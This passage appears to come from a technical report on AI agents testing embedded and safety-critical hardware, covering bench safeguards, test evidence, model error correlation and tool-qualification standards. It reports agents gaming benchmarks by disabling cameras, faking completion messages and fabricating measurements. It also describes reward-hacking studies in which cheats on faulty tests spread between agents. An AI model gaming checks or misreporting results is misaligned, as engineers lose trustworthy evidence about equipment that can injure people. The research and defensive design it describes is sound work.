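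In Zhao and colleagues' study, letting agents read the running program's messages raised the pass rate only from 79.9% to 80.8%, because agents fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke 6.1% that had worked. The pass rate reached 89.1% only when agents could also change the inputs, for example by pressing a simulated button or altering a sensor reading. In one task, a light sensor had to alternate between ultraviolet and ordinary light, but an error in the program kept it in ordinary mode, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. A working sensor would also read zero indoors, and the agent accepted the result. It found the error only after it had set the simulated ultraviolet light above zero.

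Zhao and colleagues examined 501 failures by agents that had full access to the inputs. In 43% of them, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its own test output. In another 35%, the agent tried only normal inputs and never the case that failed. Both are ordinary mistakes for a tester, and a bench can reduce the second by requiring a fixed list of fault cases.

García-Carrasco and colleagues include a task closer to safety engineering, a controller for a pressure vessel with a door. The controller must keep the vent open until it has valid readings from both the pressure sensor and the door sensor, return to that state as soon as the door opens, and never run the compressor with the vent open. The agents worked from a written description and decided for themselves when the program was ready. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 14 of 15 runs over all five tasks, including all three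 on the pressure vessel. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed 8 of 15. With only 15 runs per model, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 70% to 99%. The researchers calculate that their study could reliably detect only differences of about 45 percentage points or more between two models, so their rankings of models with similar scores are unreliable.

Measurements from real hardware helped the agents in Embedded Arena. One task was to keep a circuit's peak current at or below 32 milliamperes while it recognised objects with a camera. Averaged over the six models, agents succeeded in 16% of attempts when they saw only a score, 38% when they also had documentation, and 47% when they had measurements as well. On a temperature task at room conditions, the corresponding rates were 13%, 10% and 27%. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that leading models fail entirely without hardware feedback,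 but their detailed results include some successes without it. On the hardest model-compression task, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 40% of attempts with documentation alone and 70% with measurements.

The temperature task had a ceiling of 37 °C, the accepted upper limit for comfortable continuous wear, and the unmodified program heated the board to 55 °C. This kind of ceiling is used to grade an attempt after the board has warmed up, so protecting someone who is touching the board requires a cut-off that acts during the run.

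Zhang and colleagues also saw agents raise their scores without doing the work. The agents switched off the camera, fed in dummy images, sent data to fewer recipients than the task required, and wrote the completion message directly into the program. A second AI model read the logs to reject such attempts, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. An agent working on a brake rig could likewise print "speed signal removed" without removing the signal.

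Li and colleagues' AI agent did much better on real boards when it had short notes from human experts. It was right at the first attempt in 120 of 126 cases with those notes, compared with 87 with no notes and 84 with notes written by an AI model. This result probably overstates the benefit of the expert notes, because the experts had seen the AI's failures on the same tasks before writing them. In one of the remaining failures, a module built for 5 volts made a 3.3-volt board unstable, which a person checking the wiring could have fixed but software could not.

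These pass rates go out of date quickly. In *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the best of ten older models solved 55.6% of simple simulated circuits on the first try. The best model in EmbedGym, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 98.2% of a different set of tasks with full access to the inputs. The results also come from cheap, replaceable development boards. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with a certified brake controller, a medical device or a machine strong enough to injure someone. The percentages do not apply to such equipment, but the same kinds of failure probably occur there, because an agent can skip a step or misread an instrument on any bench.

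A simulator can often stand in for the hardware. Zhao and colleagues loaded 60 programs onto real boards, and 59 behaved as they had in simulation. The exception was a faulty compass program that failed in simulation but appeared to work on the real board. The simulator followed the compass chip's datasheet, while the chip on the board was a compatible copy that did not enforce one of the datasheet's rules. A faulty program can therefore pass on a bench and later fail in a product with a stricter chip.

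### A death during a sensor check

Unlike the radio bench, a rig with a motor can seriously hurt someone. In South Korea, a tester died in an accident during a sensor test, although early reports got an important detail wrong.

At about 7:45 pm on 7 November 2023, a robot at a paprika sorting centre in Goseong crushed and killed a man in his 40s who worked for a robot company and was checking the machine's sensor. The first reports attributed the accident to the robot's failure to recognise him. Asia Business Daily ran the headline *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, and The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) carried a Yonhap news agency report that the robot had apparently failed to tell him from the boxes it was lifting.

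Police gave a different account two days after the accident. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) reports that a police officer said the machine was not an AI robot and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another official, who spoke anonymously, said security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the machine. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," the official said. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine, but police were still looking into possible defects.

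The later account deserves more weight because it draws on the video, though it was still preliminary. But the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, uses the first version. Anyone who counts this death as an example of an AI mistaking a person for an object is relying on an explanation that police rejected within days.

The accident is still relevant to test benches because someone checking a sensor has to present it with whatever makes the machine move. The man was within reach of the arms while the machine could still act, so it could kill him even if the sensor worked correctly.

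Other workers have died in similar ways. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe, describes a machine operator at a fertiliser factory who unintentionally triggered a light sensor. The power was still on, and the arm of a palletising robot trapped him against steel rollers. The factory had added a gate to the fence after the robot went into service, and a gap let people squeeze through without setting off any safety device.

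### Protecting people and equipment

An AI agent makes this hazard worse because it can start a motor at any moment from another building, whereas a technician can usually see if a colleague is at the controls. The physical safeguards therefore have to work regardless of what the agent does.

The most basic safeguard is an enclosure that keeps people out of reach while the machine has power. Anyone who has to go in isolates the power first. The Korean accident study *가동중인벨트컨베이어 점검중협착* ("Caught while inspecting a running belt conveyor"), about a concrete-plant worker who died in 2006, recommends locking the starting control and keeping the key separately. On a bench with an agent, the lock should cut the power supply itself. A "maintenance mode" setting in the software is weaker protection, since a program that can reach the setting can clear it.

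People forget to isolate the power, so a bench also needs an interlock. Another Korean study, *재해사례연구 기계분야* ("Accident case studies: machinery"), describes a 2002 accident in which a blade caught the clothing of a worker who was cleaning the inside of a running kimchi mixer. It recommends a switch on the lid that stops the machine when the lid opens. Likewise, the guard switch on a brake rig should cut the motor's power without going through a computer.

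An emergency stop is for dangers that develop slowly, such as an overheating motor. It should cut the power independently of the agent's software, and only a person at the bench should be able to reset it. It cannot free a hand trapped in a parking brake caliper, which stays clamped without power.

Current and speed limits protect the equipment and reduce the force of any failure. Engineers can set them in the agent's instructions, in a harness or in the hardware. LoopHIL showed that instructions guarantee little. A harness can apply detailed rules, such as a maximum motor speed that depends on the caliper's position, and engineers can read and test those rules in advance. A fuse or a current limit set by hand on the power supply is cruder, but it still works if the harness has a fault. The supply's remote control has to be off, because an agent with access to it could raise the limit.

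Before switching on the power, a person should check the wiring, the guard, the limits and the planned sequence, because the agent cannot reliably check them from its terminal. This inspection can catch mistakes like the one involving Li and colleagues' 5-volt module, which the bench's own instruments may miss if they are also wired wrongly.

### A parking-brake test, command by command

Suppose an AI agent must test whether an electric parking brake stays open when the wheel-speed signal fails at 100 km/h. The rig contains the real control unit and a real caliper, which closes on a piece of brake disc behind a guard. A simulator simulates the speed signal and the driver's button. The control unit and the caliper's motor have separate power supplies, so the engineers can run the electronics with the motor unpowered.

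A harness sorts the agent's commands into three groups. The engineers write the list and the agent cannot edit it.

| Rule | Commands |
|---|---|
| Runs freely | Read recordings; draft or change a sequence; with the motor supply off, set the simulated speed, press the simulated button or cut the speed signal |
| Needs approval | Switch on the motor supply for one fixed sequence; load new software into the control unit; add motor cycles to an approved sequence |
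| Blocked | Raise the current limit; shorten the motor's cooling pauses; bypass the guard switch; reset the emergency stop; change the pass criterion or a recording once the run has begun |

The agent first drafts the test sequence and tries it with the motor supply off. It can do this a hundred times overnight without asking anyone, because nothing can move. An instrument at the control unit's connector records whether the speed signal disappears. The recording goes to storage that the agent can read but cannot write to, so a message in the agent's log cannot replace it.

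The brake passes this test if it does nothing, but it would also do nothing if its motor were unplugged. The ultraviolet sensor that read zero indoors had the same problem. The sequence therefore begins with a case in which the brake must act. The simulated driver presses the button while the simulated car stands still, and the caliper has to close and open again. If the instrument detects no motor current at this point, the harness stops the run and records no verdict.

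In the morning an engineer reads the sequence. It has one closing and opening at standstill, then twenty repetitions in which the simulated car reaches 100 km/h, the speed signal drops out and the instrument monitors the motor current for ten seconds. The engineer checks the wiring and sets the supply's current limit by hand, just above what the motor needs to clamp. Before the run, the engineer opens the guard with the motor supply on to check that the supply cuts out. The engineer then closes the guard, approves the sequence and turns the key.

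The approval covers that exact sequence. If the agent changes a step, the harness requests a new approval. Opening the guard also ends the approval. LoopHIL keeps a digital fingerprint of every program its agents load, and a brake bench can use the same method to detect changes to the sequence or to the control unit's software.

Suppose the caliper closes in the seventh repetition. The motor reaches its normal clamping current and stops, the guard keeps hands away, and the harness marks the repetition as failed because the current crossed a threshold the engineers had set beforehand. The agent may analyse the recording and suggest a cause, including a fault in the test itself. It may also draft a corrected sequence, but the original failure stays in the record and the new sequence needs its own approval.

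The list has to change with the rig. If engineers move the same test to a whole car on a ramp, switching off the motor is no longer enough to make it safe, because the car can roll if the brake is open. Releasing the brake then belongs in the blocked group until someone has chocked the wheels and cleared the area below the car, and a person at the ramp should give the command.

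## When a test result counts as evidence

Suppose the caliper on the parking-brake rig stays open in all twenty repetitions and the harness records a pass. The engineers want that result to support a claim about the car, that the brake will not close by itself if the wheel-speed signal fails on the road. The pass supports the claim only if five conditions hold:

- The test oracle is correct, so "the caliper stays open" is the right thing to expect.
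- The test traces to a requirement and actually exercises it.
- The engineers know the configuration, meaning the exact software, hardware and test that produced the result.
- The record is faithful to what happened on the bench.
- The check is independent of the work it checks.

An AI test agent can break any of these and still deliver a tidy report.

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, relies on similar conditions without explaining the reasoning. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed that reasoning for the US Federal Aviation Administration as an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about a system. They found that following DO-178C shows that software correctly implements its requirements. Correct software is safe only if a separate safety process has already included everything needed for safety in those requirements.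 Every branch of the argument ends in documents such as test results, so the case depends on their integrity, but the standard does not require engineers to demonstrate every aspect of it. Holloway and Graydon think this may explain why some applicants report needing far more effort than others to gain approval.

### Where the expected result comes from

An agent can produce a bad oracle by taking the expected values from the code it is testing. Under Regulation 13-H, a driver must not be able to release the parking brake with the ignition off. Suppose a programmer reverses a condition, so that the button releases the brake even with the ignition off. An agent writing tests for this function may run the code, see the brake release, and record "brake releases" as the expected result. The test then passes, and fails only when someone fixes the fault. Such a test is useful for checking whether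 an update has changed the controller's behaviour, but it cannot show that the original behaviour was correct.

Augusto and colleagues treat the generation of test oracles as a separate research category and cite work on its threats as well as its benefits. It is unclear how often AI agents on embedded projects copy expected values from the code under test. Engineers can prevent this by giving the agent that writes the tests the requirement but not the code.

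The agent still has to translate the requirement into something a machine can check. Tan distinguishes between whether a check is sound, meaning it gives the right answer about the condition it tests, and whether that condition matches the requirement. The parking-brake test monitors the motor current for ten seconds after the speed signal drops out at 100 km/h. A controller that closes the brake after twelve seconds, or only at 60 km/h, passes even though the check is sound.

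An oracle can also be wrong when the system under test is right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 answered 160 of them incorrectly. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, at least partly because the test itself was flawed. If several different agents give the same answer and a test marks it wrong, an engineer should inspect the test before blaming the controller.

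### Trace, configuration and record

A trace links each test to the requirement it verifies, so engineers can see which requirements have no test. An agent can fill in every row of a trace table and still get links wrong. For example, it could link a test to the rule about a broken wire between the button and the control unit, although the test only leaves the button unpressed and never interrupts the wire. A count of requirements with linked tests would still show full coverage. To check a link, an engineer can break the function that the requirement describes and see whether the linked test fails.

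The configuration includes the controller's software and hardware, its calibration values, the test sequence, the simulator and the instruments. If an agent corrects a software fault overnight and repeats only the test that failed, most of the passes in the morning report come from the earlier version of the software. If an AI model judges the results, its version and instructions are also part of the configuration, because a vendor's update could change the verdict on an identical recording. Tan makes a related point that statistical guarantees hold only for the configuration that engineers calibrated.

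In the LoopHIL experiment, agents reported measurements they had never made. An agent can also mislead by leaving out results. If it repeats a test five times and reports only the best run, it can make a bad controller look good even though every number it reports is accurate. A controller that fails half of all runs has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five. The harness should log every run that starts, including those the agent aborts.

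### Independence in the standards

Independence protects against two problems. Someone who misunderstood a requirement while building a controller will probably misunderstand it again during testing, and someone with a deadline for the controller has a reason to want it to pass. The main standards set different independence rules and apply them to different activities.

DO-178C applies its rule to individual objectives, the results a project must achieve. It requires some "with independence", meaning that people who did not develop an item must verify it. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the following counts, though other publications differ slightly on the last column.

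| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

ISO 26262 grades the independence of the people who carry out confirmation measures, which are the reviews, audits and assessments of a carmaker's safety work. 42how explains the four grades:

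- I0: the measure is advisable, and if the company carries it out, a different person should do so.
- I1: a different person carries it out.
- I2: someone from a different team carries it out, and that person does not report to the same direct superior.
- I3: someone from a different department or organisation carries it out, with independent management, resources and authority over release.

IEC 61508 requires whoever assesses functional safety to be an independent person, department or organisation. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* notes that the minimum grade of independence depends on the highest safety integrity level (SIL) in the system, and that for some levels the standard leaves a choice between two grades. An in-house group can count as an independent organisation if its management and other resources are separate from those of the main development, according to Omron's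 *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces text from the standards body. Other companies have to look outside even for an independent person. Intertek (2026), an assessment company, offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above.

These rules are about people and their reporting lines, so they fit AI agents badly. Two copies of one model have no common manager, but they may share every misunderstanding. For an AI checker, engineers need to ask which model it runs on, which documents it read, who wrote its instructions and who can discard its verdict. The last two questions matter whichever model they choose, because a checker is no more independent than the development team if that team can rewrite its instructions until it reports a pass.

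DO-178C allows automated checking. Pothon, in a guide on the software company AdaCore's website, explains that engineers can verify an untrusted tool's output through reviews, analyses and automated checks by other tools, as long as these together satisfy every objective that applies to the output. A second AI could do some of this checking. But the guidance Pothon cites describes a checking tool that is itself qualified, meaning that engineers have documented evidence for trusting it.

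### What shared misreadings cost

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent writes the software for a brake controller and implements 20 requirements wrongly. A second agent writes tests that miss 10% of such faults. If the two agents' mistakes are independent, 2 of the 20 faults go undetected.

Now suppose that in 8 of the 20 cases the testing agent misreads the requirement the same way as the coding agent. For example, the brake must hold the laden car facing up or down a 20% slope, but both agents consider only a car facing up. The tests then check for the wrong behaviour, and all 8 faults pass. The tests also miss 10% of the other 12 faults, or 1.2, so about 9 faults get through instead of 2.

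The expected number of faults that get through is N × (s + (1 − s) × m), where N is the number of faults, s is the share of them that both agents misread in the same way, and m is the share of the remaining faults that the tests miss.

| Misreadings in common | Tests miss 10% of other faults | Tests miss 1% of other faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 of 20 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 of 20 | 9.2 | 8.1 |

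Better tests barely help once the agents share many misreadings. When they share 8, a tenfold improvement in the tests leaves about one fewer fault. The team cannot spot this problem from the test log, because the tests still find 11 faults and the team repairs them.

### A second AI model as the checker

The value of s for a real pair of models has to be measured. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied it with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. In another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice.

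Using models from different suppliers only partly reduced shared errors. In the larger set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. A typical pair with neither in common still agreed on their errors about 40% of the time. More accurate pairs agreed on their errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

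Researchers also had some models grade others. A grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. Likewise, an AI judge in a test set-up can approve a misreading that it shares.

These percentages measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, not how often a second model fails where the first one did, so they are not estimates of s. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same tempting wrong answers, while an engineer's requirement can go wrong in many more ways.

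Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to s. They start from a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions that both models answer correctly or both answer wrongly. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so the expected overlap is 82%. If the observed overlap is 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so the second fails on 55% of the questions that the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. For two models with the same error rate m, that share is κ + (1 − κ) × m, which is the formula from the brake example with κ in place of s.

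Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take into account the probability each model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

In another experiment, nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlational and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice tasks. Both studies used models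 from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, today's stronger models make more similar mistakes than those did.

A second model is therefore useful mainly because it can disagree with the first. When it does, at least one of them is wrong, and an engineer has a reason to investigate. Agreement is much weaker evidence, and Tan recommends treating it as a signal, which engineers must calibrate against known answers.

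Engineers could also ask an AI to review the whole safety argument. They need the help because safety cases can be long. One for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested four models as reviewers of assurance cases from healthcare, automotive and computing projects. The reviews were useful, but some contained invented points and others were too general to help, so Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Newer models probably do better.

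### Agents that see each other's work

Even agents with different weaknesses can lose their independence if they read each other's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected value, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed the test, while cheating agents made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong value for that one input.

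Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the small models in the LoopHIL experiment. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared file of their teammates' code, which labeled any code that passed the visible tests "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Among lone agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty file and did not read that sentence. Many automated test benches also accept code when it passes the visible tests.

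Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated too. Honest agents could limit the cheating by posting a warning that named the faulty test, but early warnings worked better. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the file had no label, compared with 82% if the file already showed it as accepted.

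When agents were given a new problem and an empty file later in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, while 32% of the other agents cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting each test job with a fresh agent is therefore an easy precaution.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The choice of model is still a weak safeguard, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The task mattered too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 did on the second.

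Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the percentages do not carry over to a brake rig. However, an agent working with a test bench that has a wrong threshold faces the same choice between failing honestly and passing dishonestly. Vaid suggests labeling code "accepted" only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. Engineers could also keep rejected attempts in their own archive, outside the agents' workspace, although Vaid has not tested whether removing them stops the cheating from spreading.

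### Checks that fail for different reasons

Supporters of automated checking can accept all this and reply that a check is independent if it would go wrong for different reasons than the work it checks, even if no second person is involved. Engineers can partly achieve this with a different AI model, a formal proof or a direct measurement.

Using different models for coding and testing helps more if they also read different material. The coding agent could work from the software requirements, and the testing agent from the regulation and the list of hazards, without access to the code. Engineers can estimate how often the tests miss a misreading by planting misreadings in the code and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests catch all of 20 planted misreadings, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also covers only the kinds of misreading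 that the engineers thought of.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input, and a proof checker does not share a language model's tendencies. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Java controllers for two ground robots and an underwater vehicle. Their software extracted formal models from the code, ran three different verifiers on them and sent each failure back to the language model for correction. All 15 runs ended with fully verified code, whereas none of 30 single attempts without this feedback did.

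This is strong evidence that the code has the properties that the verifiers checked. Whether those are the right properties is again a question of fidelity. The formal models come from the generated code, and the developer never has to read them. If an AI also derived the properties from a requirement it had misread, the proof would only show that the code matches the misreading. Automated checkers can also have flaws. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes, although about a quarter of the agents reported it.

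On a test bench, direct measurement is the most valuable of these checks. A current probe on the brake motor's cable measures the actual current, however a model interprets the requirement. It exposes a fabricated result and leaves little for an AI judge to interpret. But it cannot correct a misread requirement if the agent decides what to measure and what value to expect. In the hypothetical example, a probe would correctly record that the brake holds a car facing up the slope, but nobody would have tested it with the car facing down.

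The expected behaviour therefore has to come from someone who read the requirement separately, but an engineer need not do this for every requirement. Suppose an engineer correctly reads the 10 of the 20 faulty requirements with the strictest integrity levels and writes their expected results, and 4 of the 8 shared misreadings concern those 10. The expected number of faults that get through falls from 9.2 to 5.6, of which only 1 is in the requirements the engineer covered.

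## How safety standards treat automated test tools

Safety standards already have rules on how far to trust tools such as compilers, code analysers and test programs. The standards now in force have no separate category for an AI that drafts or judges tests, so the same rules apply to it. The requirements depend on the harm a tool's mistake could do to the product and, in some schemes, on whether anyone would catch the mistake.

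Tool qualification is documented evidence that engineers can trust a software tool for a stated use without checking its output again. Engineers may also use an unqualified tool, but then they have to check what it produces. Under the European railway standard EN 50128, a company can show that a tool's output is sound through "the same process steps as if the output was done in manual operation" (quoted in Bagnara, 2021, *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*). An AI's draft of a brake test can therefore go through the same review as a junior engineer's draft.

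The rules are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose engineers could use one AI agent on an electric parking brake in any of these ways:

- Checked drafting: the agent drafts tests from the requirements, and an engineer checks each one before it runs.
- Unchecked judging: the agent runs the tests and declares each a pass or a fail, and nobody examines the recordings.
- Firmware editing: the agent also changes the controller's program when a test fails, and then judges the new version itself.

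### IEC 61508: classes T1 to T3

IEC 61508, the general standard, has rules for off-line support tools, which are programs that help engineers develop a product but do not run while the product operates. An AI test agent is such a tool, and an AI inside the product is not. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation from the certification company UL Solutions, explains the three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the controller's program. Examples are text editors and requirements tools that do not generate code.
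- T2 tools support testing or verification. An error in the tool can leave a defect hidden but cannot create one. Examples are test harness generators and tools that measure test coverage.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the controller's program. An optimising compiler is an example.

A tool's class depends on what the tool does, regardless of who checks its output. An agent that drafts tests for a person to check and an agent that judges test results unchecked are therefore both T2, because at worst they can miss a defect. An agent that edits firmware is T3. The classes cover only errors that reach the product, so they do not help protect a technician from commands the agent sends to bench equipment.

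For T2 and T3 tools, engineers must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail, and then take "appropriate mitigation measures". Having an engineer review each drafted test is one such measure. A company that wants to use a tool's judgments without checking them needs a different measure. *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a white paper by LDRA, which sells test tools, notes that the standard does not explain what would be appropriate.

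The rules for T3 tools are stricter. The company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, it needs effective measures to control the product failures that the tool's faults could cause. It must also record the T2 and T3 tools that generated items in the project's configuration, and qualify each new version of a tool.

EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because its requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the safety integrity level, and because T1 tools need no risk analysis. The lack of risk analysis matters more now that AI can edit requirements. An AI that tidies the wording of the brake's requirements produces no code, so it counts as a T1 tool, like a text editor. If it drops the words "facing up or down" from the rule about holding a laden car on a 20% slope, every later test could miss the downhill case.

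### ISO 26262: impact, detection and confidence

The car standard also considers whether anyone would catch the tool's errors. Engineers give each use of a tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 if it can do either or if the engineers cannot tell. Tool error detection is their confidence that they would prevent or detect a tool malfunction, rated high (TD1), medium (TD2), or low or unknown (TD3). Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

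| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The names are confusing because a tool confidence level (TCL) measures how much confidence engineers need in a tool, not how much they have. A TCL1 tool requires no qualification, either because it can do no harm or because something else catches its errors. Validas, a German company that qualifies tools, explains that engineers should not rely on a TCL1 tool and must verify everything it produces.

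All three uses of the parking-brake agent are TI2, so the tool confidence level depends on how well the agent's errors are detected. In checked drafting, an engineer who reads a test can spot a wrong expected value but not a missing test. If the engineer also compares the whole set of tests with the requirements, the company can argue for TD1, which gives TCL1 and requires no tool qualification. If the engineer only skims the drafts, the rating should be TD2 or TD3. The standard describes these ratings in words and sets no minimum catch rate, so the company has to justify its choice.

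When a test tool's judgments go unchecked, its tool error detection rating under ISO 26262 is TD3, which gives it a tool confidence level of TCL3. At ASIL C and D, the standard highly recommends two methods for qualifying a TCL3 tool. The company can validate the tool by testing it against its specification, or use a tool whose developers followed a safety standard.

The classification of firmware editing depends on who tests the new firmware. If only the agent judges the results, the rating is again TD3 and the level is TCL3. If engineers wrote the tests separately and an instrument records the results, those tests would probably catch most of the agent's programming errors, and the company could argue for a lower level. Under ISO 26262, an unchecked verdict is therefore a bigger obstacle than AI-written code, whereas IEC 61508 puts the code in a stricter class than the verdict.

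Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, show how engineers can use this flexibility. They distinguish a check, which detects a tool's error, from a restriction, which prevents it, for example by limiting the functions people may use. In one of their examples, a test automation tool supplies a program's inputs and compares its outputs with reference values, a compiler translates the code, and a board runs it. If the compiler damages the product's code, the outputs will very likely differ from the reference values. But if the compiler damages the test's own code, or the automation tool overstates how much of the program the tests have covered, the tests can miss a defect. Slotosch and colleagues suggest having someone inspect a log of the compiler calls, and repeating the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool.

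They applied the method to a chain of 37 tools with 136 uses in automotive software development. With the checks already in place, 11 tools needed qualification. After the engineers added further checks, most of them cheap, only one did. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Most of the team worked for Validas, which developed the analysis software. The paper is older than today's language models, but its logic applies to an AI on a test bench. A harness that rejects dangerous or irrelevant commands is a restriction, and a recording that the agent cannot write to makes a check possible. The harness and the car simulator are also tools that can hide a defect, so they need ratings too.

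### DO-178C and DO-330: five levels of qualification

Section 12.2 of DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires qualification if a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process in the standard and nobody verifies the tool's output. The aim is for the tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify the tool. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software level and on which of these criteria the use meets, as LDRA lists them:

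- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the company also relies on its output to drop or reduce some other verification process, or a development process that could affect the software.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error within its intended use.

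| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, while its output also replaces other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest level. DO-178C does not apply to cars, so suppose that the same agent tests an aircraft brake controller that runs level A software. If engineers verify everything the agent drafts, it needs no qualification. If the agent judges results and nobody checks its judgments, the use meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the company also stops reviewing the controller's code because the agent's tests keep passing, the use meets criterion 2 and needs TQL-4. If the agent edits the firmware, the use meets criterion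 1 and needs TQL-1, unless engineers verify the edited code as thoroughly as DO-178C requires for code that people write.

| Use of the agent | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 at ASIL D | DO-178C at level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked drafting | T2, with the engineer's review as mitigation | TCL1 if the review is thorough, so no qualification | No qualification |
| Unchecked judging | T2, with some other mitigation | TCL3, so qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the verdicts replace another process |
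| Firmware editing, judged by the agent | T3, with evidence that the agent meets its specification or measures to control its faults | TCL3, so qualification | TQL-1 |

The same agent, with the same model and instructions, can appear in every row, because all three schemes assess how a tool is used. A vendor's claim that its AI tester is "certified" therefore establishes little. Bagnara, also chief technology officer of the tool company BUGSENG, writes that "a tool cannot be certified, it can be qualified", only in the context of its actual use, and that the user has final responsibility. LDRA, which holds certificates from two TÜV testing organisations, considers a certificate the most cost-effective route in most cases. But it accepts that certificates don't count under DO-330, and that at ASIL D a company using its tools has to validate them in its own set-up. On either account, a certificate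 alone would not be enough for an AI that judges tests of an ASIL D parking brake.

Makers of medical devices have less guidance. IEC 62304 requires them to control tools that could affect their software but offers little on how to verify them. In the United States, the FDA also has its own rules for software that manufacturers use.

### Why language models fit the rules badly

The rules for tools in safety standards assume that a tool stays the same, gives the same output for the same input, and has a specification engineers can test it against. A compiler largely meets these assumptions, but a language model meets none of them by default.

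A tool's validation holds for the version and settings that the engineers tested. Bagnara uses a short C function to show how much settings can matter. When the compiler translates the function without optimising for speed, a single test exercises every instruction in the result. With that optimisation switched on, the same test leaves some instructions unexercised. An AI agent has more settings than a compiler, including the model, its instructions, the documents it can read and the tools it can call. A company can avoid a supplier's unannounced updates by running a downloadable model on its own computers and freezing the version, but it gives up later improvements.

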